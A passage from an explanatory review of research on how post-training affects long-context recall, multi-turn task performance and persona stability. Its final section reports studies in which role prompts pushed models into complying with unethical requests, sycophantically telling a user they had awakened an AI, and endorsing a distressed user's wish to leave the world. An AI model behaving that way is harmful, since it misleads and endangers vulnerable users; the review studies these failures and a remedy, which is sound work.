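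LOGO, a 2024 method, reduces the computing resources needed to train on long texts in another way. It uses a preference loss that needs no reference model, and it gives the tokens of short texts widely spaced position numbers, so that the model is trained on the distances between tokens found in long texts.

### When fine-tuning damages distant recall

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found much larger losses. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, not preference training, and tested the models on needle-in-a-haystack tasks.

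The models are hybrids that use standard attention in only a few layers. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a running state of fixed size. This reduces the compute needed to process long inputs, but leaves most of the recall of distant details to the few standard layers. The table shows accuracy at 256,000 tokens for two sizes of a hybrid called HypeNet, on the two harder of three needle tasks.

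| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Maths reasoning | Coding reasoning | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet 9B, harder | 67.2 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 78.4 |
| HypeNet 9B, hardest | 52.0 | 22.8 | 40.6 | 86.8 |
| HypeNet 5B, harder | 93.4 | 83.6 | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| HypeNet 5B, hardest | 75.2 | 65.4 | 91.4 | 83.8 |

The larger model lost most of its recall on the harder task after training on maths reasoning, but improved after ordinary instruction tuning on the Tülu 3 data. The 5-billion-weight model lost much less recall, and it improved on the hardest task after training on coding reasoning, although the paper's text describes a loss there. The effect also depended on length. At 32,000 tokens, training on maths reasoning raised the 9-billion-weight model's score on the hardest task from 53.0 to 98.2.

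Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to how standard attention learns. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, while its value matrices determine what information it takes from them. In step-by-step reasoning, each step depends mostly on the steps just before it. If each step depends only on the previous one, then the average training signal g for attention between two tokens a distance τ apart satisfies

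g(τ) ≤ C · e^(−τ/W)

where C and W are constants. If W were 100 tokens, the bound at a distance of 1,000 tokens would be about 22,000 times smaller than at zero. Training then adjusts the query and key matrices almost entirely to suit nearby tokens. Distant recall depends on the same matrices and can get worse as a side effect.

The assumption is strong, since a proof may return to a definition from many steps earlier. The researchers' own measurements show that maths reasoning repeats symbols over longer distances than ordinary prose does. They also saw the training signal fade with distance during pretraining, so fading alone doesn't explain why one kind of fine-tuning is harmful and another isn't.

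An experiment that restored only the query and key matrices to their values from before fine-tuning gives better support for their role. In the 2-billion-weight model, accuracy on the harder task at 128,000 tokens rose from 48.4 to 83.2, close to the original 88.0, while the score on a maths test fell by less than a point. Restoring the value matrices instead made recall worse. In the 9-billion-weight model, restoring the query and key matrices was much less effective, raising the 9.4 in the table only to 19.6.

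Zhou and colleagues tested only hybrids, most of them converted from standard transformers. A standard transformer uses full attention in every layer, so if training weakens some of the ways it retrieves a distant detail, others may still work. The study shows that post-training can damage recall of distant details, and that whether it does can depend on the content of the training data, but it gives no direct evidence about preference training.

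### Rewarding the search for evidence

Training on long documents instead and rewarding correct answers can also fail. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found that when the reward depended only on the final answer, models soon stopped getting better at locating the relevant passages.

Their explanation is that one passage often earns nothing without the others. Suppose a question requires several passages. The signal that teaches the model to select a particular one is at most

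p(1 − p) · δ · q

where p is the probability that the model selects this passage, δ is the most that the passage can add to the reward, and q is the probability that the model has also found the other passages that make it useful. If the answer needs four passages, the model selects each one independently 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point, then q is 0.001 and the signal is 0.00009. An extra point for selecting this passage, whatever happens to the others, would add p(1 − p), or 0.09, which is 1,000 times as much.

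LongRLVR therefore has the model list the passages it will use before it answers. Software compares the list with the passages known to contain the evidence, using a version of the F1 score that penalises missing passages more heavily than unnecessary ones. A correct answer earns 2 points with a perfect list and 1 with an entirely wrong list. A wrong answer with a perfect list earns only 0.1, so the model can't do well by finding the right passages alone.

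The researchers trained three models on 46,000 questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The tests went up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | RULER questions: start | Answer reward | With evidence reward | LongBench v2: start | Answer reward | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 65.0 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
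| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 75.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |

Preference training on short texts had already improved the two Qwen models' LongBench-Chat scores, but they could still gain nearly 14 points on the RULER questions. The short-text training had made their answers more helpful, but they could still get better at finding evidence.

Part of LongRLVR's advantage may come from extra information, because its evidence reward uses labels written by a much larger Qwen model and the answer-only reward does not. Rewarding the answer still matters, though. When a model was rewarded for evidence alone, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first and later declined.

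*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes reinforcement learning for long texts on a larger scale. The lab started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-weight reasoning model, and trained it on 14,100 problems averaging 34,000 tokens. It designed the problems so that the evidence lay far apart, and discarded any that the model could solve without the document. A program checked each answer, and another language model judged the ones that failed the check.

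| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 51.3 | 83.0 |
| CorpusQA (combining facts from many documents) | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Average of six long-context tests | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| LongMemEval (questions about past chats) | 60.8 | 76.4 |

The big jump on MRCR is partly due to practice, since the training included finding items in long dialogues. The 15.6-point gain on LongMemEval is closer to the peanut case, because that test requires the model to use details from earlier chats. Scores on general knowledge and science also rose slightly, so there was little sign of an alignment tax.

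The first stage of training used inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, and later stages raised the limit to 60,000 and then 120,000. The first stage produced more than three quarters of the average gain, even though test inputs were as long as 128,000 tokens. A model that learns to find and combine evidence in shorter texts can therefore apply that skill to longer ones. On CorpusQA, however, where inputs average 93,000 tokens, the later stages added more than the first.

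Long problems also made the training less stable. Correct and incorrect answers about the same document share many steps, so penalising a wrong answer also penalises some good reasoning. To address this, the lab stopped training on below-average answers whenever the model's output became too random. It acknowledges that its reward works less well for open-ended tasks, where no single answer is correct.

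### Style, retrieval and reasoning

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies trained and tested.

| Training | Models | What the test measured | Test length in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short preference pairs (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1M, already trained on long texts | Helpful answers about documents | 10,000–100,000 | Better |
| DPO on short texts (*SoLoPO*) | Qwen2.5 7B | Finding and combining facts | 4,000–32,000 | Better, but usually less so than with long texts |
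| The same | Qwen2.5 7B | Varied reasoning tasks | Under 32,000 to over 128,000 | Worse |
| LongPO on long texts (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Summaries and questions about long texts | Over 100,000 | Much better |
| Supervised training on reasoning (Zhou and colleagues) | Hybrids | Retrieving one item | 32,000–256,000 | Often much worse at the longest lengths |

Style transfers most easily because a clear, complete answer looks much the same however long the source is. A model that has learned to answer the question first and leave out irrelevant detail can do so after reading 500 tokens or 50,000. Retrieval transfers less easily because a longer text contains more material that could distract the model. Short preference pairs can still help by rewarding answers that rely on the text, as the *SoLoPO* results show, but they give the model little training in ignoring tens of thousands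 of irrelevant tokens.

Reasoning over long texts requires a model to retrieve several facts, and missing one may make the whole answer wrong. Rewards for evidence and training on long problems brought large gains in this kind of reasoning. Those methods aren't preference training in the usual sense, but LongPO and SoLoPO show that preference losses can also improve how models use long texts if the training data includes such texts.

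None of these studies took a model as capable as today's leading assistants and measured its retrieval at several lengths immediately before and after preference training on short texts. Such models may generalise better than a 7-billion-weight model from 2024, and their developers may already use long preference data. For the open models tested so far, training on short preference pairs is a useful last step after long-context training but a poor substitute for it. It could make the noodle recipe in message 80 easier to follow without making the model any more likely to check message 3 for allergies.

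## Why do models lose track of a task spread over several turns?

Models often fail at tasks when the user spreads the request over several turns, even if they can do the same tasks when the whole request comes at once and their character and manner stay the same. These conversations can be shorter than 2,000 tokens, so the failures have little to do with the size of the context window or with finding a distant fact. The evidence suggests that models fail mainly because they answer before they have the facts they need, then keep too much of that answer when the facts arrive.

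### One problem in five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split single-message tasks from existing benchmarks across several messages. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

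In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages mention Jay's opponent (a sister), the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that calculates the answer before the message about melting arrives will get three hours and then have to recalculate.

GPT-4o mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the task, revealed at most one per message, and chose the order and wording to fit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. On tasks with a right answer, software checked each attempt and ended the conversation at the first correct one. This rule favours the multi-turn conversations, since a model may get several attempts there but only one when the whole task comes in a single message.

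The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 problems. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about 20 documents. They ran each combination ten times, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces.

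Splitting a problem changes its wording, which could cause errors. To check this, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original scores on average. The pieces therefore contained nearly everything the models needed, and most of the loss came from spreading them over several turns.

Spreading a task over several turns does not cause the problem by itself either. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A model can translate the new sentences and add them to its earlier translation, whereas the message about melting snowballs changes the entire answer.

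### What the 39% measures

The paper gives more than one figure for the size of the drop. The 39% figure is the relative loss in score when a task is given over a conversation instead of in a single message, calculated for each model and task and then averaged. The main results table supports it. A second figure, 35%, appears only in the caption of the opening illustration, with no explanation of how it was calculated.

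The introduction describes a fall from 90 to 65, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. But the scores in the main table average about 67 for single messages and 40 for conversations, so 90 and 65 can't be averages over all the models and tasks. The 39% figure is the most reliable of the three, although it gives a lot of weight to tasks with low scores. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries counts as a loss of 86%.

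### Less able, or less reliable?

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems or because it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues computed two numbers from the ten scores for each problem:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose one model always solves the same six of ten problems and never solves the other four. Its average score is 60, with an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Another model solves each of the ten problems in six runs out of ten. It also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

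Real models in the split conversations were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Scores on the same problem differed by about 50 points between the best and worst conversations.

This result comes partly from how aptitude and reliability are measured. When each run scores either 0 or 100, a model that succeeds in only two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, so a drop in success rate from 95% to 50% counts almost entirely as lost reliability. The finding still matters for training, because these models sometimes write the correct reply, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

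Making models less random does not solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on single messages, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

In a further test of 31 problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable once the researchers split a problem across just two messages.

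### Repeats on newer models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They used the four tasks with right or wrong answers and released the pieces in a logical order, so that a model never received a detail before the thing it described. The last column of the table shows the effect of a remedy in which another model rewrites the conversation as one complete request.

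| Model | One message | Several messages | Several messages, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score, more than the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini did. (The 92.7 may be an error, since GPT-5.2's scores on the four tasks average 91, but this barely changes the comparison.) DeepSeek's model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, still lost over a third. The two reasoning models in the original study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were on average 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions the user never stated.

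Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may overstate the gap in today's leading assistants. But they show that models can improve greatly on single requests without closing the gap.

### A smaller gap when each message stands alone

Graf and colleagues' TurnWise benchmark tests another common kind of conversation, a series of related questions that can each be answered without the others. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat test in which a model judges pairs of replies, and put up to seven related questions and answers before each one. A judge compares the model's reply with GPT-4's reply to the same prompt alone, so the score is directly comparable with the ordinary AlpacaEval score.

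The longest conversation has about 4,700 tokens, which fits easily in any current context window. GPT-5 Chat scored 88.5 on the prompts alone and 83.5 after a conversation. When the judge directly compared GPT-5 Chat's two replies to the same request, it preferred the one from the conversation only 40.2% of the time. That rate was 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

Graf and colleagues also trained OLMo 3 7B with and without multi-turn data. Some of the added conversations consist of related questions that GPT-4.1 wrote independently of each other. The "mixed" sets also include self-talk, in which a model plays both the user and the assistant. A negative gap means the model did worse after a conversation. "Versus itself" is the share of comparisons that the reply from the conversation won.

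| Training | After a conversation | Prompt alone | Gap | Versus itself | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 10.0 | 23.9 | −13.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | −1.0 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| With 20,000, mixed | 22.2 | 24.8 | −2.6 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 37.4 | 42.8 | −5.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
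| With 10,000 conversations | 39.1 | 43.8 | −4.7 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| With 10,000, mixed | 38.7 | 44.9 | −6.2 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| With 20,000, mixed | 43.4 | 44.7 | −1.3 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The single-turn DPO result is evidence against the idea that preference training on single replies makes models worse at conversation. DPO cut the gap between the model's stand-alone score and its score after a conversation from 13.9 points to 5.4. The model kept 42% of its stand-alone score after a conversation before DPO, and 87% afterwards. Its replies after a conversation still usually lost to its stand-alone replies, so single-turn pairs had not fully taught it to reply as well in conversation.

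Adding 20,000 multi-turn conversations to the preference data reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Smaller amounts had a less clear effect. With 10,000 mixed conversations, the gap widened slightly because the score on single prompts rose more than the score in conversation.

Supervised tuning on the same kind of conversations closed the gap just as well, but with 10,000 conversations the model lost 4.6 points on checkable instructions and 5.3 on knowledge. Graf and colleagues suspect that the model was copying weaknesses in the example replies. Preference training, which depends less on the quality of the replies, left both scores almost unchanged.

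TurnWise measures whether earlier turns make a self-contained reply worse, while the snowball test measures whether a model can combine facts from several turns. A model could show no decline on TurnWise and still tell Jay to allow three hours because it failed to combine the facts.

### Early answers, misread users or stubborn replies?

Laban and colleagues partly blame premature answers. In the maths and coding tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored an average of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. The pattern held at least roughly for all 15 models, but it is only a correlation, and models may also answer later on problems they are better at solving.

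Preference training may discourage models from waiting or asking questions, which would be the obvious remedy. Training on single replies can favour guessing, as the dinner menu example showed, and Liu and colleagues argue that an early guess is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the studies of split tasks tested finished models rather than versions from before and after preference training.

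Liu and colleagues themselves prefer another explanation, which they call intent mismatch. In their view, the model can do the task but misreads what the user wants. They split the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

I is a possible reading of the user's intent, and the sum covers all such readings. If a model understands the user 60% of the time and then solves the problem in 95% of those cases, it succeeds 57% of the time, assuming it always fails when it misunderstands. Practice at maths would raise only the 95% solve rate.

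From this they conclude that neither bigger models nor better training alone can close the gap. They argue that when a user leaves something out, a model without a record of how that user talks can only assume what an average user would mean. That may well be true of some real conversations, but it doesn't fit the benchmark, where every conversation that runs to the end contains all the facts, and the bulleted control shows that models can use them.

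*Breaking Contextual Inertia* attributes the problem to the model's tendency to stick to its earlier replies. Suppose a user asks for a starter, the model suggests satay with peanut sauce, and the user then mentions that a guest is allergic to peanuts. A model with strong inertia keeps the satay and removes only the chopped peanuts on top, even though the sauce also contains peanuts.

The researchers had GPT-4o compare each final reply with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the conversation ended in a right or wrong answer. GPT-4o then looked for the source of the errors in failed conversations, only on problems the tested model could usually solve from one message. It traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn. These figures are rough because they depend on one language model's judgement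 of another's errors.

An experiment by Laban and colleagues tests the three explanations better. The user restated every fact in a final message that was as complete and clear as the bulleted control but followed a conversation full of the model's own attempts.

| Model | All facts in one message | Spread over several | Spread, then restated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
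| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss. This half is consistent with intent mismatch or with trouble combining scattered facts. The other half remained even though the last message left nothing to infer and the only remaining difference was the earlier conversation, which supports inertia. The explanations can also combine, because a model that answers too early may then stick to its wrong answer.

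Liu and colleagues' rewriting remedy doesn't settle the question in favour of intent mismatch. A second model, the mediator, turns the conversation into one complete request and passes only that to the assistant. It follows rules that another model worked out from a few failed conversations, each paired with a version of the request that succeeded. One rule tells the mediator to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The assistant therefore never sees its earlier guesses, so the inertia explanation also predicts an improvement.

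Better recall of facts helped much less than rewriting. Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 53.6 to 56.5, while rewriting raised it to 73.9. The facts were already in the context window, so retrieving them added little.

Users can get much the same benefit without extra software. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it and then pasting the result into a new conversation. The new conversation leaves out the old messages, including the model's earlier attempts at the task.

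### Using the model as its own teacher

If a model can solve a problem given in one message, its behaviour there can be used to train it to handle the same problem spread over several turns. In *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models this way, without human preferences and without a stronger model to write the final answers.

The training began with supervised tuning on example conversations in which the assistant holds off answering or asks for a specific missing fact until the last message arrives, and then answers. Each final answer is a correct one that the model itself wrote when given all the facts in a bulleted list.

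In the second stage, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher and reads the bulleted list. The student reads the conversation, including the replies it has just written. For each token of the final answer, the training compares the teacher's probabilities, p, with the student's, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Suppose the next token must be "5" or "3". If the teacher gives "5" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.10, and it would be zero if the two agreed. The student gets a signal like this for every token of the answer instead of one score for the whole conversation.

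The table shows accuracy on the maths task. The single-message scores come from the bulleted version.

| Model | One message, before training | Conversation, before | Conversation, after | One message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
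| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 |

After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy in conversation. This is strong evidence that training can close the gap, at least on this test, though it also lowered the smallest model's score on single messages by 7.6 points.

The teacher helped more when the student practiced with its own replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the supervised stage alone raised accuracy in conversation from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the teacher raised it to 60.0 when the earlier replies came from a fixed set, and to 71.7 when the student wrote them. Instructing untrained models to wait for all the information brought little improvement and sometimes made them worse.

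After further training on 45 to 201 examples, the maths-trained models also did better at database queries and tool use. Llama 3.1 8B's database score in conversation rose from 31.4 to 62.0. However, the test set has only about 100 problems per task, and the simulated users always supply the missing facts in the end. Real users may stop early or want a rough answer straight away, in which case a model that has learned to wait could be less useful than one that guesses.

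Waiting also doesn't help when the user gives a complete request and later corrects it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* tested this with maths problems that contained some wrong numbers, which the user corrected in later messages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5 7B. "Single-message guide" is the paper's method, which combines a reward for correct answers with the single-message comparison described earlier.

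| Training | Facts added one by one | Wrong facts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| Supervised | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| DPO | 63.3 | 52.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| With the single-message guide | 85.7 | 82.2 |

Each DPO preference pair came from a multi-turn conversation, with a correct final reply as the winner and the model's own mistake as the loser. Although this data directly targeted the problem, DPO failed to improve the average score of three of the four models tested. One possible reason is that DPO learns only from fixed replies, but the experiment didn't isolate this factor.

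Training a model to ask questions wasn't enough either. The same researchers applied Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM training, which rewards replies that help later in a conversation, to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on the split maths problems fell from 44.3 to 43.3, while training with the single-message guide raised it to 65.4.

### When errors add up

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without an error is

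0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Real errors tend to cluster, but this calculation, which is common in arguments about long tasks, assumes they don't. Suppose four tasks out of five are so easy that the model makes no errors, and on the fifth it makes an error in 5% of steps. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 80% of the tasks without an error instead of 37%.

Clustering can also make things worse, because a wrong answer stays in the context window and makes the next one more likely to be wrong. However, the formula counts a task as spoiled after one error, while a model that detects its mistake can often correct it. If the model corrected nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps would leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of a clean result after 100 independent steps would be 90%.

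*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up over repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. Software compares the two and gives a score out of 100.

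Ten such round trips make 20 edits. Each edit happens in a fresh session with no memory of the previous ones, so any damage carries over only through the document. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted from the first round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
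| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

All four did better than the simple prediction, as one would expect if some documents are badly damaged and others hardly at all. Most of the damage came from a few large failures. For GPT-5.4, round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for 81% of the total loss, and 45% of its runs had no such failure in 20 edits. The loss also depended on the type of document. Most of the 19 models tested could edit Python code with almost no loss, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

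Early scores did not predict later ones well. After two edits, or one round trip, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. After 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1. A rater who saw only the first round trip would have rated the models about equally, which is a practical reason to score more than one step.

Irrelevant files also did more harm as edits accumulated. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. When the model had tools for reading files, writing files and running code, its final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers had built only a basic set of tools, and a better set might help.

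These models are no longer the latest, and progress on this test has been fast. After 20 edits, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, while the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 scored 71.5.

### Better tasks from worse steps

One response to accumulated errors is to reward a model for finishing the whole task. This is expensive, because the model has to work through new conversations every time its weights change. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, reduce the cost by collecting the conversations once, from the starting model. In each one, the user simply replies that an answer is wrong and asks for another try. The model then learns by supervised tuning on the final replies, with each conversation weighted by

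exp(R / β) / Z

where R is the conversation's reward. This is the same factor that turns π₀ into π* in the exact solution for RLHF, here applied to a whole conversation. Earlier successes earn more. If a success on the first try is worth 1, one on the third is worth 0.81 and β is 0.1, the first gets 6.7 times the weight.

Rewarding a model for the whole task doesn't necessarily make each step better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on tasks such as writing code over up to ten turns. The reward depended on the final result, but the researchers also scored each step by the share of tests the code passed. During training, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

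To compare individual steps, researchers put the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situation before and after training. The trained version took the better step only 46.8% of the time in coding and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong step first, it made the better next move 67.3% of the time in coding and 65.7% in FrozenLake. It completed 38.5% of the coding tasks from the same faulty starting points, up from 22.9% before training. This is unsurprising when the reward comes at the end, because a solution that corrects an early mistake gets the same reward as one without mistakes.

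This is close to the skill that models lacked in the snowball test, where they rarely recovered from a mistake. But recovery takes time. When the 8-billion-parameter model could use all its turns, it solved 66.5% of the coding tasks within eight attempts, up from 56.8% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 31.5%, down from 42.8% before training. A user who gives up after two replies, or acts on the first one, might therefore be worse off with the trained model.

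These results come from automatic rewards on agent tasks, not from human preferences between conversations, though any reward that depends only on the outcome could have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of turns allowed during training and telling the model how many it had left. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 45.5% of the coding tasks when allowed a quarter of the turns and 66.8% when allowed all of them. The quality of single steps held steady or rose slightly, unlike with the standard training.

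## Do trained character, judgement and refusals hold over long conversations?

A model can use every fact in a long conversation and still behave differently by the end. In message 5, an assistant might tell a user that only a doctor can rule out a peanut allergy. By message 80, after hours of friendly talk and several objections from the user, it might agree that the allergy was never real. That could be sycophancy or persona drift, a gradual shift during a conversation away from the character that post-training gave the model.

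When a model's character, judgement or refusals change over a long conversation, length is only one possible cause. Long conversations also tend to become more personal, give the user more chances to pressure the model, and fill the context window with the model's own earlier replies. Length alone affects models, but erratically. The most harmful recorded changes come from conversations about the user's feelings, the user's grand ideas or the model's own nature.

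### Locating the assistant's character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including a lawyer, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. After a judging model removed the replies that didn't take on the role, the researchers averaged the activations from the network's middle layer over the rest to get a "role vector" for the character. They also collected activations from the model answering as itself.

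The role vectors differed mainly along a few directions. The most important one ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants, and it was nearly the same in all three models. The models' default character sat almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation when answering as the assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

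The position of a reply with activations h is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, which is high when the model is in its usual assistant character. Changing the position also changed the model's behaviour. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

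Much of this structure exists before post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma had almost the same main directions. Steering pretrained Gemma and Llama models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Post-training seems to select a range of characters the model could already produce, then add details such as being an AI. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for character.

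### Which conversations cause drift?

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations were about coding, writing, therapy-like talk or philosophical discussion of AI. The three open models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing. In the other two, they moved much further away, whichever model played the user.

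A model stayed in character when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit, but drifted out of it when they disclosed emotional distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice or pressed it to describe its inner experience. One simulated user pressed it by complaining that it was "still hedging" about itself.

The researchers also tried to predict a reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. This is plausible, but messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Predicting position from both the latest message and the previous position would better separate the effect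 of that message from the effect of the earlier conversation.

One of their case studies shows more directly that drift is reversible. A user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the model moved away from the assistant end and complied with unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations of how to research investments, and the model gradually moved back toward its trained character even as the conversation grew longer. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

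Distance from the assistant end only moderately predicts harmful replies. The researchers tested Qwen on thousands of combinations of a role in one message and a harmful request in the next. Across models, the correlation between position after the first message and the rate of harmful replies to the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

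### Keeping the activations in range

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy called activation capping, which changes the activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position the method allows. If v has length one and τ is 5, a reply at position 7 is unchanged, because min(2, 0) is 0. A reply at position 3 gets 2v added to its activations, which raises it to 5. The researchers set τ near the position of an average assistant reply and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

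Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to elicit them. Scores for maths, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The researchers chose the best of many settings based on these same tests, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

These prompts were short, and the evidence for long conversations comes from a few replayed examples. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had awakened Qwen, and mentioned that relatives were worried. The normal model told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The capped model hedged its claims and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised a sign of serious distress. The replays used the same user messages each time, so they don't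 show how a user would have responded to the capped models' replies.

### Is the tie to the persona loose?

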